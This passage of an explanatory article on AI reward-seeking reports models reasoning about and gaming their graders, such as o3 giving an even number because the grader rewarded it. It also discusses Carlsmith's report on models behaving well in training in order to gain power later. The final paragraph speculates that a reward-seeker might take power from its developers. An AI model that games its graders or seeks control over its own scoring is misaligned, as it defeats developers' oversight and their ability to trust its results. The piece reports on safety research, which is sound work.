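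In one example chosen by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned openly about this and gave an even number. On tests designed to bring out such behavior, early and late versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of their written reasoning. Systems may also take the grader into account without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of this in about 5 percent of a sample of training episodes. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that attending to the grader had been helping it score well.

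The order was reversed in people, whose desires evolved long before anyone understood evolution. Carlsmith's 2023 report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later includes a thought experiment in which people who know about genes and have contraceptives go on evolving for thousands of generations. Those who have the most descendants might come to want descendants for their own sake. They might also have large families as a means to something else, such as outnumbering a rival group. Or they might find contraceptives disgusting and babies irresistible. These possibilities match the three kinds of motivation in Mallen and Shlegeris's model, and even very long selection need not produce a desire for descendants for their own sake.

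AI training continues after the system has learned about its objective, so it resembles an imagined future in which natural selection keeps acting on humans who understand genetic fitness more than it resembles the human past. A system that understands its objective can pursue it, but a system that pursues a mix of proxies could still earn the same score.

Some researchers have suggested removing information about training from the text that models learn from, which would put them in a position more like that of ancestral humans. Puria would remove details of specific tests but is wary of removing general knowledge about graders. If a model knows when an automatic grader is judging it, it may limit its habit of obeying the letter of the task to those situations. If it could no longer tell, it might bring the same habit to its work for people.

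It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would do after release, when nothing may be scoring it. Mallen thinks it might act as though it were still in training, and that developers might keep training it during use so that it keeps behaving reasonably. Much would then depend on how long it believed an episode lasted. A system that expected a score at the end of each short task would have little chance to seize control of the scoring. If it treated its whole deployment as one episode, it would have far more time, and taking power from its developers might become the best way to get a high score.
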